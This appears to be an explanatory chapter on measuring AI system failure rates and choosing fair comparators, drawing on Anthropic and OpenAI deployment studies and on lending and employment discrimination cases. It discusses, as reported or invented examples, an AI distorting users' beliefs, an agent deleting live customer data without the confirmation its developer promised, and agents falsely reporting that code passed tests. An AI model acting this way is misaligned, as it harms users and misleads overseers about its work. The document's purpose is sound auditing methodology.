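Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured how often conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterward. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot or write every message the user sends to a romantic partner.

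The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer service, between December 12 and 19, 2025. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of disempowerment potential and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability.

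Distortion of the user's beliefs about reality was the most common severe kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, although they expect rates to differ between providers.

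About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so the overall rate could fall simply because more programmers started using Claude.

To validate the judge, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus matched the person exactly on 74% of them and came within one level on 96%. This is broad agreement, but it is weak evidence that the 0.076% rate is accurate. A judge that rated a moderate case as severe would still be within one level. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the study found. Fifty conversations, chosen to include extra severe cases, can't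 rule out an error rate that low.

Mistakes by Haiku, the first model, matter less. In a test on 5,000 other conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it discarded the same share of severe reality distortion cases, counting them would raise the rate only from 0.076% to 0.086%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates. The differences between topics are more convincing because they are so large, unless the judge wrongly flags conversations about personal matters much more often than others.

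Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

### Measured and predicted rates at OpenAI

OpenAI published newer rates in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. One was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool as a calculator. This happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. The judge examined only the last response in each sampled excerpt, so this is a rate per response. If each response carried the same independent risk, about 0.35% of conversations with ten responses would include calculator hacking.

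Williams and colleagues mainly wanted to predict such rates before a model's release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response, had the new model write a replacement, and judged the result. In 13 of the comparisons, the rate of banned content changed at least 1.5-fold between models. The method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts predicted it in seven. But the method predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 21 times that. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

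Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users donated in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Predictions from about 100,000 of these were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An academic could therefore use donated chats to roughly estimate how often a chatbot gives a certain kind of bad answer, but not how often the email assistant falsely says it sent a message.

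### What the records leave out

Even a company's own sample excludes many users. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. These exclusions protect privacy, but they remove many of the settings where an agent could do the most damage. People may also be more likely to use temporary chats for sensitive subjects, in which case the sample would understate how often those subjects come up.

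Privacy rules also limit how investigators can check their work. In the Claude study, automated systems summarized groups of sampled conversations and nobody read the originals, so the researchers couldn't check a random sample of the flagged conversations by hand. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user came back later and regretted following Claude's advice.

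Retention limits make trends harder to measure. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated to study changes over the previous year. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations, especially after May 2025. But the people who rate conversations may have changed. For example, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, users will submit fewer ratings complaining about those mistakes, and other problems will make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more frequent.

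Donated records have their own gaps. Baumann and colleagues describe their contributors as early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Claude Code. They also calculated how unrecorded sessions could change the average success rating, which was 73.2 out of 100 according to their judge. If 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without entering the dataset and deserved a zero, the average would be 65.9. With 30%, it would be 51.2.

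An investigator can do the same for a failure rate. Suppose business customers make 30% of the email assistant's requests, but their contracts keep them out of the sample, and the failure rate among consumer accounts, which make the rest, is 0.5%. The overall rate is also 0.5% if business customers have the same rate, but it is 0.95% if theirs is 2%, perhaps because their mail systems are more complicated. Without evidence about business customers, the investigator should report 0.5% as the rate for consumer accounts only.

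## Choosing what to compare the reported case with

A failure rate of one in 5,000 is hard to judge without another rate to compare it with. The choice of comparison can determine the result, and readers of a viral post often accept its comparison without asking whether it is a good one.

### The Apple Card complaint

On November 7, 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began complaining on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched that August. The bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats most of a couple's property as shared. He also wrote that her credit score was higher than his, according to Fortune (2019). Other customers, including one of Apple's founders, replied with similar stories.

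The New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied for the card before the complaints began. It used regression, a statistical method that compares people while holding other recorded factors constant. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or resulting from a neutral rule. The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments.

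Spouses can be poor comparators, even though they share a home and money and usually differ in sex. Goldman Sachs assessed each applicant's own credit history, and spouses often have different ones. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, and in others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a long record of repaying different kinds of debt as a sign of reliability, so a person with only one card may get a lower limit even if she always pays on time. A better comparator for Hansson's wife would have been a man with a similar income and credit history who applied at about the same time.

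The Twitter replies were also a selected sample, because couples where the wife had the higher limit had little reason to join a discussion of sexism.

The department did criticize how the bank treated its customers. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) recounts that Hansson and his wife could not get a clear reason for the decision, and that staff told them an algorithm set the limits. The law required the bank to explain refusals but not low limits, and new cardholders had to wait six months to appeal. Within days of the complaints, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised the limits of Hansson's wife and the Apple founder's wife to match their husbands'. The increases are weak evidence that the original limits were discriminatory, since the bank had good reason to end a public argument, but they do show that it could have reviewed limits much faster.

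### What the Apple Card investigation left open

An average can hide a problem that affects only some women. *Black Loans Matter* (2020), which appeared before the department's findings, warned that the bank could have treated a large subgroup of women worse even if women as a whole did as well as men. For example, if men and women with similar finances both had an average limit of $6,000, half the women might have $8,000 and the other half $4,000. The paper had no data showing that this had happened, but the department's report doesn't describe any test for it.

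Borrowers with "equivalent credit characteristics" may also differ in risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, cites research on higher-risk borrowers in which credit scores overestimated women's risk of default. Suppose a score predicts that a man and a woman each have a 4% chance of default, but women with that score default only 3% of the time. If a lender gives both the same limit because their scores match, the woman gets worse terms than a man who is equally likely to repay. The department also acknowledged that income and credit history can reflect past discrimination even when a lender obeys the law.

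Outsiders also can't check the analysis. The report gives no estimate of any remaining gap between men and women, no margin of error and no full list of the factors in the regression. In 2022 someone requested the applicants' data, including their gender, race, income and credit limits. The department replied that it could not find a record containing all of that data, according to a letter reproduced in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

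The report doesn't say how the department identified which applicants were women, either. Examiners often have to infer sex from first names when they study loans other than mortgages. Misclassifying some applicants probably wouldn't have hidden a large gap. If there were equal numbers of men and women and the department misclassified 5% of each, a real gap of $1,000 would appear as $900.

The investigation is good evidence against the claim that the bank generally gave women lower limits than men with similar credit records. It is weaker evidence about particular groups of women, and it doesn't establish whether the credit records were fair.

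### How similar a comparator has to be

In employment law, a valid comparator is a "similarly situated" person. Plaintiffs who use the *McDonnell Douglas* method of proof often have to show that the employer treated such a person better than them. Courts disagree about how similar the two must be.

*Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019) concerned Jacqueline Lewis, a Black police detective in Georgia who had had a heart attack. In 2010 her chief required all officers to carry Tasers and receive a five-second shock in training. Her doctor recommended against using a Taser or pepper spray on or near her, so the chief put her on leave. The city fired her 21 days later, saying she had used up her leave and not completed the paperwork for more. She pointed to two white male officers who had failed fitness tests. The city gave one 90 days to improve, and he passed on his second attempt. It kept the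 other on leave for 449 days before firing him.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that comparators must be similar "in all material respects". Ordinarily, they will have engaged in the same basic conduct, been subject to the same policy and usually the same supervisor, and had a similar work history. The majority thought requiring "nearly identical" comparators was too strict. It also rejected a test that accepts any comparison that isn't useless, because such a comparison might not rule out ordinary explanations for the employer's decision.

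Lewis still lost. The majority said the two men had been on leave under a different policy, which didn't exist when the city fired her, and that they could fix their fitness problems but her heart condition was chronic. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, dissenting in part, objected that the city had judged all three officers physically unfit to patrol. She warned that a court can almost always find a difference if it looks hard enough.

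In *Coleman v. Donahoe*, Judge Hamilton (2012) took a more flexible approach for the Seventh Circuit. The Postal Service had fired Denise Coleman, a Black clerk with 32 years of service, after she told her psychiatrist that she was having thoughts of killing her supervisor. According to her evidence, two white male mechanics at the same site had held a knife to a Black coworker's throat, and the manager who approved her dismissal had suspended them for a week. The trial court rejected the mechanics as comparators because they had different jobs and a different direct supervisor.

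The appeals court reversed that decision. The same manager had disciplined all three employees for breaking the same rule, and the mechanics' conduct was arguably more serious. Hamilton wrote that the mechanics might have been punished more lightly because managers thought them less dangerous, or because they were white or male, but surely not because they were mechanics. He warned that demanding nearly identical comparators could create an "insurmountable hurdle".

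The two courts are closer than they seem, because Hamilton also used the phrase "in all material respects". They differ mainly over what is material. His opinion offers a practical rule: a difference between two employees matters only if the employer took it into account. (Neither court decided whether discrimination had occurred. They decided whether the evidence was strong enough for the case to continue.)

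A strict enough test leaves no comparator. Suppose an employer has 10,000 workers and a court requires a match on ten yes-or-no characteristics that are unrelated to each other and each divide the workforce in half. About ten workers will match. If the court requires 14 characteristics, there will probably be none. A developer could likewise dismiss every complaint about an AI agent by insisting on a comparison case with the same model version, instructions, tools, files and wording.

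For an AI system, a difference is material if it could have changed what the system did. An investigator can often test this by changing that feature and rerunning the request, which is impossible with an employer's past decision. If an agent is just as likely to delete files in a Python project as in a Java one, a difference in language is no reason to reject a comparison.

### Hazelwood: the same hires against different labor pools

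The choice of comparator matters as much for statistics as for individual cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district outside St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two school years, the district had hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. Whether that number was suspiciously low depended on the comparison group:

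| Comparison group | Share who were Black | Expected number among 405 hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9 | None |
| Teachers in St. Louis County, without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |

For the county and city together, the expected number is 405 × 0.154, or about 62.4, and the standard deviation is √(405 × 0.154 × 0.846), or about 7.3. The shortfall is (62.4 − 15)/7.3, or about 6.5 standard deviations. For the county alone, the shortfall is (23.1 − 15)/4.7, or about 1.7. The opinion gives these results only as "more than six" and "less than two", and says that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make it doubtful that the district hired without regard to race.

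The trial court had compared the teachers with the pupils and found nothing suspicious. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because the district hired from among qualified teachers.

The harder question was whether to include teachers from the city. St. Louis was trying to keep its teaching staff 50% Black, and Hazelwood argued that this drew Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to find out, among other things, how many teachers the city's policy had diverted and how many city teachers would have preferred to work in districts like Hazelwood. It added that the right figure might lie between 5.7% and 15.4%.

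The shortfall reaches two standard deviations if the pool was about 6.1% Black, and three if it was about 7.7%. In 1970, 42% of teachers in the city's schools were Black. If city teachers made up only 5.5% of the people who might realistically have taken a job in Hazelwood, and county teachers made up the rest, the pool would have been 7.7% Black. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented because he thought the government had already won, noted that a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city when it hired them. He estimated that fair hiring would have produced 30 or 40 Black teachers, which implies a shortfall of 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations. The figure of 1.7 standard deviations therefore depends on the unlikely assumption that city teachers weren't part of Hazelwood's labor pool.

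Even a shortfall of 1.7 standard deviations isn't evidence of fairness. One of Stevens's law clerks calculated that chance would produce one that large only about 5% of the time. Stevens said that however much weight this result deserved, it pointed toward discrimination and couldn't help the district rebut the government's other evidence.

Hazelwood wanted the courts to look at the people who had applied. In 1972–73 it received 2,373 applications for 282 jobs, but the two sides disagreed about whether the records showed how many applicants were Black. The Court said that reliable applicant data would be "very relevant" and left the trial court to find out whether any existed. Stevens objected that Hazelwood had offered no such data at trial, and that a losing party can always imagine further evidence.

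Applicant data would have ruled out some explanations, such as a lack of interest in working in Hazelwood. But they could have hidden the effects of the district's own recruiting. In the early 1960s its recruiters visited mostly white colleges and did not seriously recruit at either of Missouri's two predominantly Black four-year colleges. If this discouraged Black teachers from applying, the district would have hired few of them even if it chose fairly among its applicants. Similarly, a developer that surveys only its current customers about deleted files will miss the people who left because an agent deleted theirs.

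The period a count covers also matters. In 1973–74, 22 of the district's 1,231 teachers were Black, more than five standard deviations below the expected number even with the 5.7% figure. But the district had hired many of those 1,231 teachers before March 1972, when Title VII began to cover public employers. Similarly, a count of an AI system's failures since launch may reveal little about its current version.

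In a dispute like this, each side will favor the comparison that helps it. An investigator should therefore choose the comparison group before calculating the result, or publish the results for every plausible group.

### How bank examiners compare loan files

Examiners at the FDIC, a US bank regulator, and other agencies find comparators one case at a time when they look for disparate treatment in lending. They start with denied applicants from a protected group and approved applicants from a control group, such as Black and white applicants for the same kind of loan. They set aside everyone who was clearly qualified or unqualified and keep the marginal cases, because discrimination is more likely when a loan officer has room for judgment or can help an applicant qualify.

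They then group the denied applicants by the reason for denial and rank them by how close they came to qualifying. The one who came closest is the "benchmark". An approved applicant who was no better qualified than the benchmark is an "overlap approval", and the bank has to explain why it treated the two differently.

Suppose a bank denied three Black applicants because their debt payments were too high, at 41%, 44% and 48% of their income. It approved three white applicants with ratios of 40%, 42% and 46%. The denied applicant at 41% is the benchmark, so the approvals at 42% and 46% are overlaps. The approval at 46% also overlaps with the denial at 44%.

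Examiners have to adjust the numbers if the bank helped some applicants more than others. In the FDIC's example, a bank counts an approved applicant's short-term overtime pay, which lowers his debt ratio to 42%. A denied applicant's ratio would have fallen from 46% to 41% if the bank had counted her overtime too. The examiner uses 41% for her, so a denial that had looked reasonable now looks suspicious.

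The bank can reply that the applicants weren't similarly situated. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook from the federal regulator of national banks, tells examiners to check whether the bank applied its explanation consistently. If a bank says it approved a white applicant because he was a longtime customer, it should be able to show that it gave Black longtime customers the same advantage. The handbook recommends skepticism when a loan officer cites a "gut feeling". A bank that blames random inconsistency has to show that white applicants also received the unfavorable treatment and that Black applicants also received the favorable treatment.

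Under the handbook, a clear difference between just two files can be an apparent violation. But a file review doesn't produce a reliable rate, because examiners look for marginal cases. They normally need at least five denials from the protected group and 20 approvals from the control group to use the method. In July 2025 the OCC removed disparate impact from the handbook, but it kept this review, which examiners use to detect disparate treatment.

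An investigator can do something similar with an AI agent's logs. If the complaint is that the agent deletes data without asking, the marginal cases are ambiguous requests, such as "tidy up this folder". The investigator would pair sessions in which the agent deleted something with sessions in which it asked first, and look for pairs in which it had clearer permission to delete in the session where it asked. If the developer says the affected users had turned confirmations off, the investigator can check what the agent did for other users with the same setting.

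A language model is more likely than a bank to be inconsistent at random, so one pair of sessions is weaker evidence than one pair of loan files. The investigator should therefore rerun both requests many times. If the behavior turns out to be random, that may rule out favoritism, but a complaint about lost data would still stand.

### Five comparators for an AI system

The wording of a complaint often suggests what to compare the case with. If a user says an agent has become reckless since its last update, the natural comparison is with the earlier version. If the user says nobody should trust AI with a database, the comparison should be with the people who would otherwise do the work.

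| Comparator | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| An earlier version | Did an update change how often this happens? |
| Another model on the same tasks | Would a different product do better? |
| A person doing the same job | Is the AI riskier than the work it replaces? |
| The same request with one feature changed | Did that feature affect the outcome? |
| The developer's stated policy | Did the system do what its developer said it would? |

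Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up the old test data", and it deletes a table of 12,000 customer records from a company's live database. The user posts the log, and the developer confirms it is authentic. The agent was running version 5 of its model. All the figures below are invented.

**An earlier version.** The developer finds 80 unrequested deletions in 400,000 cleanup requests to version 5, or one in 5,000. Version 4 had 30 in 300,000, or one in 10,000. The overall rate doubled because version 5 could change a live database in a larger share of requests. Every deletion happened in a session with this access, which version 4 had in 60,000 requests and version 5 in 200,000. Among those requests, the rate fell from one in 2,000 for version 4 to one in 2,500 for version 5.

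The new model therefore seems no more likely to delete data when it has access, but it has access much more often. If users chose to give it more access, blaming the model for the whole increase would be unfair. But if the developer turned access on by default as part of the update, the doubling is a real effect of the update, and comparing only sessions with access would hide it.

**Another model.** The investigator gives version 5 and a rival model the same 1,000 ambiguous cleanup requests, using copies of real databases. Version 5 makes 20 unrequested deletions and the rival makes eight. But version 5 leaves only 50 tasks unfinished, while the rival leaves 300, often because it stops to ask for permission. If all the deletions happened in finished tasks, version 5 made 2.1 per 100 finished tasks and the rival made 1.1. The rival still looks safer, but a customer would have to decide whether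 fewer deletions are worth the interruptions.

The choice of tasks can make this comparison unfair. Suppose two models each fail on a random 1% of 10,000 tasks. If an investigator collects the 100 tasks that the first model failed and gives them to the second, the second will fail about one of them and look 100 times as reliable, although the two are equally good. Tasks taken from viral complaints about one product have the same problem, so the investigator should pick tasks without knowing which model failed them.

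One option is to compare the agent with people who do the same work. Suppose database administrators wrongly delete data in one of every 1,000 cleanup jobs, and an AI agent does so in one of every 2,500. The agent is safer per job. But if a company's administrators did 500 such jobs a year and its agent does 10,000, the expected number of wrongful deletions rises from one every two years to four a year. The company needs both the rate per job and the yearly total to decide how much of the work to hand over.

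The human rate is also likely to be the least reliable number in the investigation. People don't log every mistake, and an administrator who deletes a table but quickly restores it from a backup may never report the deletion. An experiment with volunteers can also mislead, because people may be more careful than usual when they know someone is watching. The fairest comparison is with the people who would actually do the job, including any colleague who normally checks their work.

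The deleted table was called "customers_test", although it held real records. In a paired test that changes only the table's name, the investigator reruns the request 200 times with "customers_test" and 200 times with "customers". The agent deletes the table 60 times under the first name and four times under the second, so the name clearly contributed to the deletion.

The result doesn't show that the user was to blame. The new name also changes what the request appears to mean, since a careful person, too, might think that "customers_test" was test data. The investigator still has to ask whether the agent should have looked at the records before deleting them. The result applies only to this request and setup, and another user's deletion may have had a different cause.

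**The developer's policy.** The developer's help page says the agent asks for confirmation before it deletes live data. The log shows it didn't ask. This case alone proves that the agent broke the stated policy, provided that the page said so at the time and the user hadn't turned confirmations off. Bank examiners similarly check whether a loan officer followed the bank's own written standards.

This comparison can reward developers for promising little. If a rival's help page says only that its agent "may" ask for confirmation, that agent can delete the same table without breaking the rival's policy. A developer can also follow a bad policy perfectly. To compare products, an investigator should therefore hold them all to the same written standard, such as "the agent asks before deleting live data unless the user has clearly told it not to".

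## Separating the system's behavior from other causes

Even with a well-chosen comparator, two rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the systems. People give different work to different AI models, and different kinds of borrowers apply to different lenders. Confounders like these can make the better system look worse.

### How the better agent can have the worse record

Suppose a company's programmers use two coding agents, and an auditor counts how often each one falsely says that its code passed the tests. The figures in this example are invented.

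| Tasks | False reports by agent A | False reports by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90 of 900 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Easy | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |

Agent A's overall failure rate is almost three times agent B's, but A fails less often than B on both hard and easy tasks. The programmers think A is the stronger agent, so they give it 90% of the hard tasks, where both agents fail more often. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

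The auditor can correct for differences in the agents' work by applying each agent's rates to the same mix of tasks. If A had done all 2,000 tasks, it would have made about 110 false reports, and B would have made about 170. The company actually had 124, so a manager who moved all the work to B based on the totals alone would have increased the number of false reports.

The correction works only if the tasks within each category are similar. If programmers save the hardest tasks for A, A's true advantage is larger than the table suggests. Transluce's coding sessions have the same problem because nobody assigned the tasks at random, and Transluce warns against using the sessions to compare models.

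### Regression and missing variables

A table is enough to control for one confounder, but ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 categories, many of them empty. Courts usually handle many factors with regression, which New York's financial regulator also used to investigate the Apple Card. According to the National Academies, discrimination cases are among the most frequent uses of regression in court.

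For a dispute over pay, a simple regression could be

salary = a + b × education + c × years of service + d × race + remainder.

Software finds the values of a, b, c and d that bring the predicted salaries closest to the real ones. If race is 1 for Black employees and 0 for white employees, d is the estimated pay difference between Black and white employees with the same education and service, so a d of −$400 would mean that Black employees earn $400 less. The remainder is the part of salary that the listed factors don't explain.

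In the example of the two agents, a regression that omits task difficulty puts A's rate of false reports 5.8 percentage points above B's. Including difficulty puts A's rate 3 points below B's. This second figure is an average, since A's rate is 5 points lower on hard tasks and 1 point lower on easy ones, so a single regression estimate can still hide variation between tasks.

No regression includes every factor, so the losing side can always name a missing one. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that objection in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). The North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service had kept separate Black and white branches until 1965 and paid its Black agents less. The plaintiffs' regression, which controlled for education, length of service and job title, showed that Black employees earned $331 less than similar white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. The lower courts rejected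 it because it left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

The Supreme Court disagreed. In a passage that Bloomberg Law reproduces, it reasoned that leaving out a variable normally affects "the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility." A judge should therefore usually consider a regression that covers the major factors, but give it less weight if it omits others. The Court also noted that the Extension Service had listed other factors that affect salaries but hadn't tried to show that accounting for them would eliminate the gap.

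The court acknowledged in a footnote that some regressions might be too incomplete to admit at all, but most courts largely ignored the footnote, according to Bloomberg Law. The decision also reopened older disputes. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1987), a federal court in New York had already dismissed a claim of pay discrimination at a medical school, but the appeals court told it to reconsider how much weight the regression evidence deserved.

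A missing factor can explain a gap between two groups only if it is more common in one of them and affects the outcome strongly enough. If the counties that pay less employ the same share of Black agents as the others, leaving out the county doesn't create a racial gap. In 1959, when skeptics claimed that some hidden trait explained the link between smoking and lung cancer, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out a limit on what such a trait could explain. If one group has twice the failure rate of another, a single yes-or-no trait can explain the whole difference only if it is at least twice as common in the first group and at least doubles the failure rate.

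When a developer says that "user behavior" explains everything, an investigator can check whether that behavior differs enough between groups to account for the problem. Suppose an email assistant makes false reports three times as often for one mail provider's customers as for everyone else, and the developer blames attachments. If 30% of that provider's customers send attachments and 20% of other users do, attachments can't be the whole explanation, because sending them is only 1.5 times as common among that provider's customers.

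### The Boston mortgage study

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders in the United States to report their applications and decisions. Around 1990, these reports showed that lenders turned down minority applicants far more often than white ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and that these explained the gap (Boston Fed, 2020).

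Munnell, Browne and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tested that reply in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1992) by collecting the missing information. The bank asked local lenders for 38 more facts about every 1990 application from a Black or Hispanic borrower, about 1,200 in all, and about each of a random sample of 3,300 from white borrowers. The analysis used about 3,000 applications with usable records.

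The lenders were partly right. Minority applicants did have more debt, weaker credit histories and larger loans relative to the value of the property. After Munnell and colleagues controlled for these and other characteristics of the applicants and properties, the ratio of minority to white denial rates fell from 2.7 to about 1.6. If lenders had turned down 10% of white applicants, those ratios would mean minority denial rates of 27% before the adjustment and 16% after it. The controls would account for 11 points of the 17-point gap, leaving six.

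The study influenced bank examiners and drew heavy criticism. Browne, in a reply also titled *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, answers four objections:

- **Missing variables.** Critics said lenders knew things about applicants that the researchers still hadn't recorded.
- **The wrong model.** Lenders have different standards. If minority borrowers apply more often to strict lenders, a regression that pools all the lenders can show a racial gap even if each one treats its own applicants equally.
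- **Errors in the data.** Some records contained implausible values. Even random errors can matter, because a badly measured credit history is a weak control and leaves part of its effect to show up as an effect of race.
- **Defaults.** Critics argued that if lenders held minority borrowers to a higher standard, the borrowers they approved should have defaulted less often than white borrowers, and this didn't seem to be so.

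According to Tootell, another of the study's authors, the economist Gary Becker and others raised the objection about defaults. The objection compares average default rates, but discrimination affects borderline applicants. Suppose a bank accepts white applicants with up to a 10% risk of default but minority applicants only up to 6%. Among the white borrowers it approves, 80% have a 1% risk and 20% have an 8% risk, so 2.4% default. Among the minority borrowers, 60% have a 1% risk and 40% have a 5% risk, so 2.6% default. Minority borrowers default slightly more often, even though the bank holds them to a stricter standard, because a smaller share of them have only a 1% risk.

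Browne reports that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after the researchers took into account the concerns of some of their strongest critics. She was defending her own study, so independent reviews carry more weight. In the most thorough one, published in 2002, the economists Stephen Ross and John Yinger concluded that errors and missing variables did not account for the gap, but that differences in lenders' standards made it hard to say how much of the gap came from unequal treatment of similar applicants.

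So there is good evidence of a gap among applicants with similar recorded finances, but the explanation for it is less certain. The study may be most useful in later disputes for its method, which was to collect the information that the lenders said was missing.

### Navy Federal's approval gap

The same dispute arose again in December 2023, when CNN published an analysis of Navy Federal Credit Union, which lends to members of the military and veterans. Tolan, Ash and Marsh reported in *The nation's largest credit union rejected more than half its Black conventional mortgage applicants* that Navy Federal had the widest gap between Black and white approval rates of any major lender. According to a letter from Senator Kaine's office, the credit union approved 77.1% of white applicants, 55.8% of Hispanic applicants and 48.5% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans in 2022.

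CNN also controlled for more than a dozen variables, including income, debt, property value, down payment and neighborhood. Navy Federal was still more than twice as likely to turn down a Black applicant as a white one. But the public data don't include credit scores, cash deposits or an applicant's history with the lender. The federal regulator of credit unions had found smaller gaps across the industry in 2020 and 2021, with minority applicants 1.2 to 1.9 times as likely to be denied. It warned readers not to treat those gaps as evidence of discrimination because its data also lacked important information about credit risk.

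Cornfield's limit shows how large the missing differences would have to be. The approval rates imply that Navy Federal turned down 51.5% of Black applicants and 22.9% of white ones, a ratio of about 2.2. Suppose it ignored race and denied 10% of applicants with good credit scores and 70% of those with poor ones. Credit scores would then explain the whole gap if 69% of Black applicants and 22% of white applicants had poor ones. Nobody can rule out such a large difference without the scores, and several smaller differences could add up to the same result.

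Differences in who applies could also affect approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, then encourages 500 people with weaker finances to apply and approves 100 of them. It now lends to more people, but its approval rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. This might explain some of Navy Federal's gap if the lender, which describes itself as the nation's leading lender to Black borrowers, attracts Black applicants whom other lenders would discourage. Navy Federal would need to produce evidence for that, as *Bazemore* suggests.

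Laquita Oliver, a Black applicant, sued Navy Federal three days after CNN's story, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union*. Eight other applicants later joined the case. They say Navy Federal puts everyone's data through a secret underwriting algorithm that produces the gap. On May 30, 2024, Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed their intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue. She also refused to let the nine represent other applicants, because the applicants' circumstances varied too much.

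On February 9, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly reversed her decision by two votes to one. ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal's mortgage lending practices* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs still can't seek damages for the whole group, but it was too early to stop them from seeking a change in the lender's practices on everyone's behalf. In the opinion, which Navy Federal Credit Union (2026) attached to a later filing, the majority lists questions to be resolved with evidence: whether the lender uses one algorithm for every applicant; if so, whether that algorithm causes the disparities, "as opposed to some other variable(s)"; and whether the lender can justify using it.

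One reason Judge Julius Richardson dissented in part was that the disparities differed between loan products and minority groups. CNN found, for example, that Navy Federal had approved nearly 70% of Asian applicants. These differences are a fair reason to doubt that all minority applicants suffered the same harm. But they are weak evidence against a common cause, because one algorithm can easily affect groups differently if their finances differ.

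The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Navy Federal Credit Union, Applicant v. Laquita Oliver, et al* (2026) shows that Navy Federal had until June 9, 2026, to ask the Court to review the decision. None of these rulings decided whether Navy Federal discriminated. The lender could use the credit scores it has to check how much of the gap they explain, but CNN and the public don't have those scores.

### Controlling for too much

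Controlling for more variables doesn't always make a comparison fairer. Some variables are partly a result of the conduct under investigation, and controlling for them can hide that conduct. Lawyers call these tainted variables.

Suppose a bank denies every applicant whose debt payments exceed 43% of income, and its loan officers count overtime pay for white applicants but not for Black applicants. A white applicant and a Black applicant have the same debts, wages and overtime, but the officer records a ratio of 41% for the white applicant and 46% for the Black applicant. The bank approves the first and denies the second. It also denies white applicants who have no overtime and a ratio of 46%. If an analyst controls for the recorded ratio, race will seem to make no difference, because the officers discriminated earlier, when they recorded the ratio.

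Job titles can have the same effect in pay cases. The regression in *Bazemore* compared Black and white employees with the same title. If an employer promotes Black workers more slowly, that comparison understates the total pay gap because it leaves out the pay they lose by having lower titles.

An investigator can make this mistake with an AI agent by controlling for prompt length. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 similar tasks to each of two more agents, C and D. Users start with a short prompt and replace it with a longer one if the agent misunderstands them. The auditor again counts false reports that the code passed its tests.

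| Final prompt | False reports by agent C | False reports by agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Short | 12 of 600 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

The overall rates correctly show that C is more than twice as likely as D to make a false report. Comparing prompts of the same length makes the agents look equally reliable because it ignores how C's misunderstandings lead users to write so many long prompts. C misunderstands 40% of the first prompts, and D only 10%.

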